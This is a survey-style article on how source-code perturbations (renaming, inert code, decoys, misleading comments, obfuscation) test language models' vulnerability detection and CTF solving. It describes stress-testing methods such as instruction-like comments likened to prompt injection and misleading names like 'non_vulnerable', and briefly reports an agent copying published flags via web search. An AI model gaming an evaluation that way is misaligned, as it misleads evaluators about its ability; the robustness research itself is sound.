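# Perturbed Source Code as a Test of Language Models: Obfuscation, Decoys and Misleading Comments

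## What a perturbed code benchmark tests

A perturbed code benchmark is a set of program samples, each with a clean version, which is the original code, and one or more variants that read differently but do the same thing when they run. Researchers ask a language model the same question about every version, often whether the code contains a security flaw, and compare the answers. A model that has worked out what the code does should answer the same way each time. Researchers were testing small neural networks this way by 2019, and they now test chat models and agents that work through whole code repositories.

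### Vulnerabilities, labels and agents

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in C. A function copies a user's text into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, and replaces certain characters with longer codes. The programmer reserved four bytes per character, 129 bytes in all, but an ampersand becomes `&amp;`, which takes five. The function accepts up to 31 characters, and 31 ampersands need 155 bytes, so the last of them are written past the end of the buffer. This is an out-of-bounds write, which ranked first on the 2023 list of dangerous software weaknesses kept by MITRE, an American non-profit.

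The string of 31 ampersands is a proof-of-concept input (PoC), an input that triggers the vulnerability when the program runs. Reserving five bytes per character would fix the function. Many benchmarks pair the vulnerable version of a function with its patched version.

The ground truth is the benchmark's recorded correct answer. In its simplest form, it is a single digit. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, write it as a function *g* that assigns 1 to code with a vulnerability and 0 to code without one. Ullah and colleagues also wrote a short explanation of the flaw for each of their samples, so that they could grade a model's reasoning as well as its answer. People produce these labels and sometimes get them wrong. When Risse and Böhme inspected 100 functions labeled vulnerable in a popular dataset, they confirmed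 68, found no vulnerability in 23, and could not decide on the other 9 after spending ten minutes on each.

Some benchmarks show a model one function and record its reply. Others test an agent, which *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines as a scaffold together with the language model that drives it. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, files and a budget, runs its commands, returns the output, and stops when the budget runs out. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and the same model may do better or worse in a different scaffold.

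### When two programs count as the same

The semantics of a program is what the program does, as opposed to how its text reads. Mahmud and colleagues call two programs observationally equivalent if, on every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same error, have the same outside effects (such as writing a file), and either both finish or both run forever. In symbols, with obs(*P*, *x*) for everything an observer can see when program *P* runs on input *x*:

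*P* ≡ *P′* if and only if obs(*P*, *x*) = obs(*P′*, *x*) for every *x*

A semantics-preserving transformation always turns a program into an equivalent one, meaning one that behaves the same on every input. This is a demanding condition, which benchmark builders can support with tests but rarely prove. Even harmless-looking rewrites can break it. Replacing `a + b` with `b + a` is safe when both are numbers, but if they are pieces of text, it joins them in the wrong order.

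Risse and Böhme define "semantic-preserving" more loosely, as describing any transformation that leaves the vulnerability label unchanged. One of their rewrites reorders a function's parameters, which keeps the label correct but could change the result of existing code that passes arguments in the old order. The looser definition is often the one that matters for a security benchmark. The strict definition also has a gap, because the C standard does not define what happens after an out-of-bounds write, so there may be no fixed behaviour to compare on the inputs that trigger such a flaw.

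### The inference from a changed answer

Let *M*(*P*) be the model's answer about program *P*, and *g*(*P*) the correct one. If the correct answer depends only on what the code does, then two programs that behave the same (*P* ≡ *P′*) have the same correct answer, *g*(*P*) = *g*(*P′*). If the model answers differently about the two, we can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing *g*. Something other than the code's behaviour changed the answer, such as a name, a comment or the order of the lines.

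Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by Chen and colleagues. Their report, available online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), presents it as a way to test programs without an oracle, meaning an independent source of correct outputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of some number *x* but does know that sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*), so a calculator that returns different values for the two has a bug. With code models, the equivalence of the two programs serves as the identity. Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that use the method on such models and found it under several names, including adversarial attacks, counterfactual examples and obfuscation.

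A changed answer on a single run is weak evidence that the perturbation caused it, because language models' outputs are partly random. Ullah and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to zero and asked the same question about the same unmodified sample ten times. Under one prompt, it answered correctly eight times and wrongly twice. A researcher who had changed the sample between two of those runs could easily have blamed the change for a different answer. To account for this, Mahmud and colleagues run each agent repeatedly on both the clean version and the variants, and report confidence intervals for the difference.

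An unchanged answer proves much less than a changed one. *Towards a Complete Metamorphic Testing Pipeline* (2023) notes that a system can pass every such test and still contain faults. For example, a model that calls all code vulnerable will not change its answer when the code is altered. Ullah and colleagues' results contain a clear case. When they asked the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an open model from Meta, a plain question about 84 lightly altered samples, it lost no correct answers. On the medium-difficulty pairs they repeated ten times, drawn from the same two classes of weakness, the model called both the vulnerable and the patched version vulnerable every time.

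### Kinds of perturbation

Renaming and layout changes are the lightest. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, started from a Java method that sorts an array and renamed one variable throughout:

```java
// before
if (array[j] > array[j+1]) {
    int temp = array[j];

// after
if (ttypes[j] > ttypes[j+1]) {
    int temp = ttypes[j];
```

They gave both versions to code2vec, a neural network that predicts a method's name from its body. It predicted `sort` for the clean version, with a probability of 98.54%, and `contains` for the variant, with 99.97%. Layout changes affect only things like spaces and line breaks. In one of Ullah and colleagues' tests, extra whitespace in the ampersand function changed a Google chat model's verdict from vulnerable to not vulnerable.

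Obfuscation includes renaming but can also change the data or the control flow (the order in which statements run). Mahmud and colleagues use a mild form, turning `if A and B` into an `if B` nested inside an `if A`. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) uses a much heavier one, PyObfuscator, which renames every identifier, encrypts the text strings and compresses the result. A changed answer on heavily obfuscated code is weaker evidence that the model relied on names. Such code is harder for anyone to read, even a person who understood the original perfectly, so the model may fail because the task is harder.

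Inert code never runs or has no effect. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, add a single statement at the beginning or end of a program:

```java
if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }
```

`HOLE` stands for a variable name to fill in later. The condition is never true, so the computer skips the rest. Yefet and colleagues needed only to add the unused declaration `int upperhexdigits;` to the sorting method above to make code2vec predict `escape` with a reported probability of 100%.

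A decoy is inert code designed to attract the model's attention. Mahmud and colleagues take a method name that appears in a bug report and add a method of that name whose body never runs:

```python
def <name>(self, *args, **kwargs):
    if False:
        ...
```

An agent that searches the repository for the term will find this dead method alongside the code it needs.

Comments are notes for human readers that the computer ignores, so builders can add them with little risk of changing what a program does. Many inserted comments are neutral filler. A misleading comment is a false statement about the code, for instance that a function checks the length of its input when it does not. In an instruction-like comment, the builder tells the model what to conclude or do, as in prompt injection. Names can mislead in much the same way. When Ullah and colleagues renamed unsafe functions `non_vulnerable`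 and asked a plain question about 12 such samples, two Google models and Code Llama each failed on eight or nine that they had previously got right, compared with one for GPT-3.5 and none for GPT-4.

Composition means applying several transformations to the same sample in sequence. If each step preserves behaviour, so does the whole chain, so builders can generate a very large number of variants. The eight transformations in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' study yield about 32,000 different sequences of five. The transformations' effects can also interact. Unrolling a `while` loop, which means copying out one iteration in full, had no effect on one of the study's networks by itself but made other transformations more damaging.

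### Early results, 2019 to 2023

The first of these studies looked for the worst case. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its internal weights to reduce its error. Yefet and colleagues froze the weights and adjusted the input instead. They represented a variable name as a vector *v*, chose a wrong answer *y*<sub>bad</sub>, and took a step in the direction that made the wrong answer more likely:

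*v′* = *v* − *η* ∇<sub>*v*</sub> *J*(*θ*, *c*, *y*<sub>bad</sub>)

Here *J* is the network's error when *y*<sub>bad</sub> is treated as the correct answer, *θ* the frozen weights, *c* the code and *η* the step size. The result is a score for every possible name. The method renames the variable to the highest-scoring name, checks the prediction and repeats the process if necessary. In tests on three kinds of network, using Java and C# code, it forced a chosen wrong answer up to 89% of the time and some wrong answer up to 94% of the time. The method requires access to the network's internals, or to those of a similar network, and the percentages do not measure how often an ordinary programmer's renaming would cause an error.

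Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the gap between random and gradient-chosen changes using F1, a score that combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of right answers it finds. Renaming a local variable lowered the F1 of one of their networks by 0.3 points when the name was random and by 2.2 when the gradient method chose it. Wrapping the code in an error handler lowered it by 2.5 points in the random case and 9.4 with the gradient method. When the search chose the most harmful of all eight transformations for each program, the network's F1 fell from 37.8 to 23.3. Training the network on these worst cases raised its F1 under attack to 32.0 and its ordinary F1 to 40.7.

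Both studies mostly asked networks to name methods, a task without a single right answer. In one example, Ramakrishnan and colleagues added logging statements, and a network called code2seq changed its prediction from `indexOfTarget` to `search`. The benchmark scores the new name as wrong, though a programmer might accept it. Whether a function contains a vulnerability has a more definite answer.

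Risse and Böhme tested six vulnerability detectors, all language models with extra training for the task, using 11 transformations and two datasets. On average, the detectors lost only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on one dataset and 0.043 of F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the other. The effect varied widely by transformation. Adding whitespace and renaming identifiers changed very little, while pasting code from the training set into a comment turned between 2.1% and 11.5% of predictions from right to wrong, depending on the detector.

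Their more important result is that training on perturbed code, the obvious remedy, helped only when the test used the same transformation. In that case the detectors recovered about two thirds of what they had lost. When the test used a different transformation, they recovered nothing and on average did slightly worse than with no remedy. The detectors had got used to particular rewrites. A model can likewise score high on a perturbed benchmark because it has already trained on the kinds of variant in it.

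Ullah and colleagues applied the test to general chat models with SecLLMHolmes, a framework of 228 code scenarios: 48 written by hand, 30 from real projects and 150 altered versions. They ran eight models in October 2023. Changing function or variable names, or adding library functions, led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for Google's PaLM2 and 17% for GPT-4. Some of these changes are nontrivial, such as adding a call to a well-known safety function where it does not fix the flaw, which the researchers class as a stress test.

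The percentages are based on only 9 or 12 samples for each type of change, and they depend heavily on the prompt. With the plain question, GPT-4 lost no correct answers across the 84 samples with trivial changes. With a prompt that told it to reason step by step like a security expert, it lost 12. GPT-4 was already inconsistent on unmodified code, so some of those 12 losses are probably due to chance.

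All eight of these models are now several generations old, and the simplest perturbations have much less effect on newer ones. Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models released between June and December 2025 on security challenges and found that renaming, or a single type of inserted code, barely affected them. Composed transformations and heavy obfuscation still affected their performance.

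## Obfuscated vulnerable code in four languages

Most early tests of language models covered renaming and a few other light changes, usually in one or two programming languages. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, applied 19 obfuscation techniques to 565 vulnerable files in Solidity, C, C++ and Python, and asked 15 models to find the flaws. On average, the models found only slightly fewer flaws in the obfuscated code, because two larger effects nearly cancelled out. Obfuscation hid many flaws the models had found in the original code, but it also led them to report many they had missed there.

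### Three classes of obfuscation

Li and colleagues sort the techniques into three classes and 11 subcategories. Layout obfuscation changes how the code is written, data-flow obfuscation changes how it stores and retrieves values, and control-flow obfuscation changes the path execution takes through it. Each removes or weakens cues that models have learned from ordinary code, where names, comments and structure usually match what the program does.

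| Class | Subcategory | What the rewrite does | Cue it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Identifiers | Replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones | Hints in names such as `isAdmin` |
| Layout | Comments | Deletes comments | The programmer's stated intent |
| Layout | Formatting | Changes spaces, indentation and line breaks | The familiar look of the code |
| Layout | Single language | Swaps equivalent constructs, such as `for` and `while` loops | The usual way to write a step |
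| Layout | Mixed languages | Moves part of the program into another language | The vocabulary of one language |
| Data flow | Encoding | Writes constants as longer expressions | Recognisable numbers and strings |
| Data flow | Structure | Groups, splits or reorders variables, or changes their scope | The visible link between related values |
| Data flow | Storage and access | Fetches a value at run time instead of stating it | The origin of a value |
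| Control flow | Extension | Adds inert code and conditions with a fixed outcome | The contrast between working code and padding |
| Control flow | Restructuring | Flattens nested code into a single loop | The nesting and order of steps |
| Control flow | Replacement | Turns the program into codes for a built-in interpreter | The original statements themselves |

The classification also lists misleading comments, but Li and colleagues tested only the deletion of comments.

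The control-flow techniques need some explanation. The conditions with a fixed outcome are called opaque predicates, which Feng et al. (2025), in *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, describe as always-true or always-false conditions that confuse analysis. The computer takes the same branch every time, but a reader has to work out which one. Flattening puts each block of code inside one loop and uses a variable to choose which block runs next. Here is a harmless example:

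```python
# before
total = price + tax
print(total)

# after
step = 1
while step != 0:
    if step == 2:
        print(total)
        step = 0
    elif step == 1:
        total = price + tax
        step = 2
```

Both versions print the same total, but the lines in the second no longer appear in the order they run. Replacement, usually called virtualization, turns the program into a list of invented instruction codes and adds a small interpreter to run them. A reader has to understand the interpreter first to know what the codes do.

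### How the experiment worked

Solidity is a language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The 128 Solidity files come from the SmartBugs collection and average only 35 lines. The 143 C files come from the PrimeVul dataset, and the 84 C++ and 210 Python files come from ReposVul. These files are longer, with averages for each language between 172 and 256 lines. Li and colleagues left out files over 500 lines and, except in Solidity, kept at most five files per language for each type of weakness.

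OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the files. Li and colleagues grouped some of the techniques, which gave 12 variants of each file and 6,780 variants in all. The 15 models came from the Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI families. Those with published sizes ranged from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The 15 included six pairs, each with a standard model and a reasoning model of the same size. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer.

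Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded each answer on a scale of 1 to 4:

- 1: the model reported no vulnerability.
- 2: it reported one or more vulnerabilities, but not the recorded one.
- 3: it reported the recorded vulnerability and nothing else.
- 4: it reported the recorded vulnerability along with others.

A grade of 3 or 4 counts as a detection. A comparison is a downgrade if the model detects the flaw in the clean version but misses it in the obfuscated variant, and an upgrade if the reverse happens. If *d* is the share of comparisons that are downgrades and *u* the share that are upgrades, obfuscation changes the detection rate by *u* − *d*.

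Every file contains a vulnerability and the scoring does not penalize extra reports, so a model can raise its score by listing more possible flaws.

### Detections lost and gained

The table below gives averages over the 15 models and 12 kinds of variant. Downgrades and upgrades are shares of all comparisons (23,040 for Solidity). The last column divides the downgrades by the clean detection rate, because a downgrade is possible only where the model found the flaw in the clean code.

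| Language | Detected in clean version | Downgrades | Upgrades | Net change, in points | Share of clean detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | −2.6 | 18% |
| C++ | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | −2.8 | 48% |
| C | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | −1.3 | 58% |
| Python | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | −0.8 | 44% |

Li and colleagues conclude that Solidity is the most sensitive of the four languages because it has the most downgrades and the most upgrades. But the last column shows that models kept more than four in five of their Solidity detections, while they lost around half in the other languages. Models found far more flaws in the short Solidity files to begin with, so more detections could be lost. No model found more than 29% of the flaws in the clean C, C++ or Python files, so the results for those languages rest on few detections.

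Virtualization had the largest effect, followed by mixing languages. Li and colleagues reported an "attack success rate" of about 80% for virtualization in C and C++, and about 75% for mixed languages. After virtualization, the share of flaws detected by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 29% to 5% in C and from 24% to 5% in C++, but only from 78% to 74% in Solidity. Older models also struggled with mixed languages. *Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could handle basic obfuscation of JavaScript but could not decipher code from Wobfuscator, a tool that translates parts of a JavaScript program into WebAssembly, a lower-level language.

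Renaming had no consistent effect. It lowered DeepSeek-V3's detection rate by 12 points in C++ and raised it by 4 in Python. The rate for OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 5 points in Solidity and rose by 4 to 6 in each of the other languages.

### Why obfuscation might help

Li and colleagues think that some rewrites remove misleading surface cues, so the model focuses more on the vulnerable code. Their best evidence is that deleting comments helped DeepSeek-V3 find more flaws in all four languages, by 3 to 5 points. A comment usually describes what the programmer meant the code to do, so a model that relies on it may miss a mistake. But GPT-4o gained only 2 points in Solidity from the same change, and lost 1 to 5 in the other languages.

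A simpler explanation for many of the upgrades is that models report more flaws of every kind when code looks strange. Li and colleagues also counted how often each model reported any vulnerability, right or wrong. Renaming the identifiers in the C files raised this rate from 39% to 80% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, while its rate of correct detections rose from 8% to 17%. Both before and after renaming, the model's report included the right flaw for about one in five of the files it flagged, so it was reporting more flaws without identifying them more accurately.

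A benchmark that includes safe code would penalise this behaviour. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 22 models on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of Java test cases, using precision, recall and F1. Precision falls when a model raises false alarms. Renaming variables, methods and classes lowered most models' scores.

Chance probably accounts for some of the changes too. Li and colleagues set the temperature close to zero, but GPT-4 was inconsistent even at that setting in Ullah and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues do not report how often a model changed its verdict when given the same clean file twice, so it is hard to tell how many of the upgrades the rewriting caused.

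### Model size, reasoning and type of flaw

Li and colleagues report that models below 8 billion parameters lost more detections, while growth beyond that size brought little further improvement. Only two of the models with published sizes are below 8 billion, and both are 7-billion-parameter models built on Qwen. The two 8-billion-parameter models are built on Llama, so the difference may have more to do with model family than with size. In their summary of the same results, Li and colleagues also describe larger models as less stable under obfuscation than smaller ones, which is hard to reconcile with the first finding. The two descriptions possibly conflict because a model that finds more flaws in clean code has more results that can be downgraded.

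The same problem affects their conclusion about reasoning models. They say these models do better on clean code but, in the Qwen and Llama families, are more likely to lose detections after obfuscation. Their detection rates do not match the claim about clean code. Across the six pairs and four datasets, the reasoning model did better on clean code in 8 of 24 comparisons, worse in 13 and equally well in 3.

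Reasoning models did prove more robust to obfuscation in *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026), though on a different task. Models had to recover readable code from obfuscated pseudocode, an approximate reconstruction of a compiled program. ChatDEOB, a specialised model, did best under mild obfuscation, scoring 78.24% for preserving the program's meaning. Its advantage shrank as obfuscation became more severe, and DeepSeek-R1 was more robust, scoring 62.89%.

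Largely the same types of vulnerability had the most downgrades and the most upgrades. They included unchecked low-level calls in smart contracts, faulty access control, and memory errors such as out-of-bounds reads and writes. Li and colleagues suggest that these flaws depend on small details, such as a missing bounds check, which a rewrite can hide or expose. Other sensitive flaws require a reader to follow the code across several functions. One is reentrancy, where a contract calls outside code that calls back into the contract before the first call has finished.

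However, these rankings count cases, so a type that is common in the dataset will tend to have many of both. The 128 Solidity files cover only nine types of vulnerability, while the 143 C files cover 119. Most of the C types therefore have only one file, which is too few to tell whether obfuscation affects one type more than another.

### Coding agents

Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5-Codex. For each dataset, they chose the five files with the most downgrades among the 15 general models and the five with the most upgrades. The agents usually detected more flaws than the general models, both before and after obfuscation, although DeepSeek's models did better on some Python files. Most of the agents' losses came from virtualization and inline assembly, which is low-level processor code embedded in a program.

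The choice of files favoured the agents. Files were put in the downgrade group because the general models had failed on them, so those models were bound to look fragile. With five files in a group, a single file changes the detection rate by 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues call the agents "substantially more robust" in one place but describe the effect of obfuscation on them as "almost identical" in another.

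Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 inside Copilot to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. On the Python files, it did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 alone and better than Copilot with GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5 rather than the scaffold caused Copilot's weaker result. On some kinds of obfuscation, DeepSeek-V3 did worse inside Copilot than alone. They take this as a sign that an agent may not make full use of a model it was not adapted for, but they trace the losses to one Python file and one C++ file.

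### A language model as the obfuscator

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply the same set of techniques in four languages, which few existing tools could do. But this makes the results harder to trust, because a language model rewrites the whole file and may drop a line, repair the flaw or introduce a new one, whereas a conventional obfuscator applies a fixed rule. If GPT-4o accidentally repaired a flaw, a model that then reported nothing would be right, but the benchmark would count its answer as a downgrade.

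Li and colleagues say they checked every variant by hand and corrected the errors. That meant reading 6,780 files, many of them deliberately hard to read, whose clean versions average about 180 lines. They do not describe running the variants or testing whether the vulnerability could still be triggered.

Other researchers have used stricter checks. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) keeps a variant in its dataset only if it passes the original program's tests. Feng et al. cite a formal proof that one implementation of flattening preserves behaviour in CompCert, a C compiler. Such checks are harder to apply to a file taken out of a larger project, because the file often cannot run by itself. Errors are common even when people write the transformation rules. In *Semantic-preserving transformations as mutation operators*, Hort et al.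 (2025) implemented 39 published transformations meant to preserve behaviour and found by manual inspection that 23 did not. Conventional obfuscators can also break a vulnerability.

Two of Li and colleagues' results could be signs that GPT-4o rewrote the code incorrectly. The first is that models failed more often when obfuscation had made the code shorter or simpler. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss of helpful context, but models would also fail more often if GPT-4o had left out part of the program, including the flaw.

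DeepSeek-V3 reported some vulnerability in every virtualized C++ file, compared with 70% of the clean ones. GPT-4o wrote a new interpreter for each virtualized file, and these interpreters may have memory errors of their own. A model that reported one of those errors but missed the original flaw would receive a grade of 2, which counts as a failure. The way the variants were made may therefore partly explain the large effect of virtualization in C and C++, but only tests that run the code could show how much.

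### Protected code

Companies often obfuscate software to protect it from copying. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can still work with such code, for example when an authorised team needs to maintain it. They gave seven models 164 short programming problems with solutions in C++, Go, Java or JavaScript and asked for a translation into Python. They measured Pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's first answer passes the tests. The five kinds of obfuscation were two forms of renaming, inert branches, the removal of comments and whitespace, and CodeCipher, a method that learns changes intended to confuse language models.

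They also tested a common precaution, which is to have the model restore the code to a readable form before it translates it.

| Model | Clean | Obfuscated | Restored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% |
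| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |

Two models did better on obfuscated code, one of them by 13 points. The models could not raise their scores by reporting more flaws, because each translation had to pass the tests. The reason for the 13-point gain is unclear. Wen and colleagues limited each answer to 2,500 tokens, which is tight for a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, so changes in the length of its answers may have contributed.

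Restoring the code before translating it lowered the score of every model but one. For GPT-4.1, it fixed 69.8% of the translations that obfuscation had broken but introduced errors into 8.4% of those that had stayed correct. The second group was much larger, so the overall score fell. In one case where restoration helped, GPT-4.1 had mistranslated a binary search after `low`, `high` and `mid` were renamed `a`, `b` and `c`, but translated it correctly once the names were restored.

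Model size did not predict the results. CodeLlama-70B did far worse than CodeLlama-7B even on clean code, apparently because it tended to give long answers with several alternative solutions.

The best models scored well on Wen and colleagues' test, but it was easier than Li and colleagues'. Its problems are in the style of HumanEval, a well-known public benchmark, so the models may have seen them in training. The input also included the original task prompt, which in HumanEval describes the function in English, so a model might be able to write the function from that description without understanding the obfuscated code. Wen and colleagues also did not test flattening or virtualization.

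Results for inert code depend on the setting. On the Java problems, the seven models averaged 59.9% with inert branches and 54.1% on clean code. In tests of ten vulnerability detectors in 2026, inert code improved performance on Devign and reduced it on Big-Vul, two widely used collections of vulnerable code. In the same tests, renaming harmed detectors that read the text of the code but had little effect on those that read only its structure.

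## One security challenge in 24 versions

Li and colleagues used one language model to rewrite their code and another to grade the answers, and either could make mistakes. Honarvar and colleagues, most of whom work at Imperial College London or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used no language model for either task. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites small security puzzles by fixed rules, and each answer is a secret string that a program can check. In results from February 2026, models solved 98.0% of the original puzzles but only 64.0% of those in which the tool had inserted four kinds of extra material together. Almost every failed run ended because the model had used up its token budget, so the lower scores may reflect extra work as much as a failure to understand the code.

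### Capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the solver finds and exploits a deliberate weakness in a program or system to recover a secret string, the flag. A simple example is Dynastic, from *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions. The solver receives a Python script and its output, an encrypted message that contains the flag. The script moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message, counting from zero, so `FLAG` would become `FMCJ`. Moving each letter back by the same amount reveals the flag.

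Many CTFs are public, so models may have seen them or their solutions in training. In *CTFusion* (2026), agents were about twice as accurate on a well-known public benchmark as on unreleased challenges from live competitions. One agent with a web search tool found published solutions to the public challenges and sometimes copied the flags from them. Rewriting a public challenge partly fixes this. The new text doesn't match anything the model has seen, but the flag and the way to find it stay the same.

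### How the tool rewrites a challenge

Renaming replaces the names of variables, functions and classes with programming words or with random strings in various alphabets. In Dynastic, for example, `to_identity_map` becomes `filter_l`.

The second transformation inserts nested loops, the outermost of which never runs. One of the loops in Dynastic begins:

```python
while ((ord(',') + ord('P')) * ord(str('G'))) % 2 != sum(range(10)) % 3:
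```

`ord` gives the numeric code of a character, which is 44 for a comma, 80 for `P` and 71 for `G`. The left side is the remainder when (44 + 80) × 71 = 8,804 is divided by 2, which is 0. The numbers from 0 to 9 add up to 45, which is divisible by 3, so the right side is also 0. The loop runs only if the two sides differ, so it never runs. Inner loops can reuse variable names from the real code, so a reader cannot use the names to tell which loops to ignore.

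Inserted conditionals are either `if` statements with a false condition or error handlers wrapped around existing code. An error handler is slightly riskier because it can hide an error that the original program would have reported. The handler in the published example cannot do this, because it surrounds a function definition and catches only file errors.

The program never uses the inserted functions. Some have names close to those of real functions, such as `encrypt_` in a program that already has `encrypt`. The inserted comments are random strings, stock English sentences about programming, and fragments of HTML, SQL and other languages.

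The combination inserts loops, conditionals, functions and comments, one kind after another. Later insertions can land inside earlier ones, so a comment may describe a loop that never runs. Each kind gets an equal, reduced share of inserted code, so the total stays close to the amount used for a single kind.

The last transformation is heavy obfuscation with PyObfuscator, a third-party tool. The solver receives a short command that decompresses a block of bytes and runs the result. Even after decompression, the code is hard to read. In one challenge, the tool replaced the number 65537 with code that builds the string "200001" character by character and converts it from base 8.

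### The tree of versions

Honarvar and colleagues call the set of versions made from one challenge a family. To make each version, the tool applies or skips renaming, then adds one of four kinds of insertion, all four, or none, and finally applies or skips the obfuscator. That gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions, including the clean one.

The versions form a tree in which each variant differs from its parent by one step. Comparing a variant with its parent shows what that step did, and comparing the same step in different branches shows whether its effect depends on the other steps. But the combination counts as a single step, so the tree has no version with, say, only loops and functions. Including every possible mixture and order would have made the experiment far too large.

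Each challenge has a reference solution, called the golden solution, that recovers the flag. Evolve-CTF uses this solution to confirm that every variant is still solvable. The check may miss some errors in challenges like Dynastic, where the encrypted message is separate from the code that the tool rewrites. A correct decryption script would recover the flag even if the rewriting had damaged the code and left the model with a false description of the cipher.

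The easiest challenges provide some further evidence that the rewritten programs still work. Three of them require little more than running a Python file, sometimes with a password or other input. Models solved nearly all versions of these three, including the obfuscated ones, which would have been unlikely if the rewriting had broken the programs.

### The experiment

The 16 challenges are all in Python. Two come from *Cybench* and 14 from Intercode, another public collection. Three only need to be run, three are decryption problems, and ten require the solver to understand or change a small part of the program, for instance by disabling a line that makes it exit early. Five of those ten are variations on the same password puzzle, so the set is less diverse than 16 unrelated challenges would be.

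Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. They tested four of them again with a high reasoning setting, making 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted each version five times, for 24,960 runs in total and 1,040 for each position in the tree.

The models worked as agents inside Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, where they could run shell commands and Python scripts. In each run, a model could use up to 200,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and submit up to three flags. Intercode challenges also had a limit of 50 messages.

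The five attempts account for randomness in the model but not in the rewriting. Evolve-CTF chooses names, positions and inserted code at random, and the experiment used one variant of each kind per challenge, so another variant of the same kind might have been easier or harder.

### Solve rates

| Version | Solve rate | Change from clean version, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.0% | |
| Renaming | 97.3% | −0.7 |
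| Comments | 97.0% | −1.0 |
| Conditionals | 95.1% | −2.9 |
| Functions | 94.3% | −3.7 |
| Loops | 88.5% | −9.5 |
| Combination of all four insertions | 64.0% | −34.0 |
| Renaming, then combination | 55.7% | −42.3 |
| Obfuscator alone | 28.4% | −69.6 |

The differences for renaming and comments are small enough to be due to chance. The 90% confidence interval is 96.7% to 99.3% for the clean versions and 95.8% to 98.9% for the renamed ones.

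The experiment by Honarvar and colleagues hardly tested their conclusion that models "see through" misleading comments. Most of the inserted comments were meaningless or unrelated to the program. Some of the English ones were false, such as a comment in Dynastic about bypassing a sandbox, but the tool had drawn them from a general list without regard to the surrounding code. A model could ignore such comments as noise, so their small effect is weak evidence of how models respond to comments that make specific false claims about the code.

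The obfuscator's effect is larger than it appears in the table. If models solved the three simplest challenges every time, a 28.4% solve rate over all 16 challenges means about 12% over the other 13. By the same calculation, the rate for the combination falls from 64.0% to about 56%. Applying renaming or insertions before the obfuscator made little further difference on average. All 12 obfuscated versions had solve rates between 22.9% and 28.8%.

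The low rates under obfuscation also suggest that models were not simply reciting flags from memory. The flag is the same in every version, so a model that had memorised it could have submitted it no matter how unreadable the code was. Models may still have remembered how to solve some of the challenges.

More reasoning had no consistent effect. Honarvar and colleagues scored each configuration by how often it beat the others on the same version of a challenge, counting a tie as half a win. The high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.1's score from 46.4% to 52.4% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60.4% to 56.1%. Qwen 3 Max and Kimi K2 barely changed. Longer reasoning uses up a fixed budget sooner, which may have offset some of its benefit.

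### The arithmetic of composition

If the four insertions had independent effects that simply added up, the combination would lower the solve rate by

9.5 + 2.9 + 3.7 + 1.0 = 17.1 points,

to 80.9%. Another way to combine them is to multiply. Loops left models with 88.5/98.0, or about 90%, of their original successes, and the other insertions left 97%, 96% and 99%. Multiplying the four shares together predicts a solve rate of 81.8%. The actual rate was 64.0%, a drop of 34.0 points and about twice what either calculation predicts.

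Even this comparison understates the effect, because the combination used about a quarter as much of each insertion. If harm were proportional to the amount of inserted code, a quarter of each would cause a drop of about 4.3 points.

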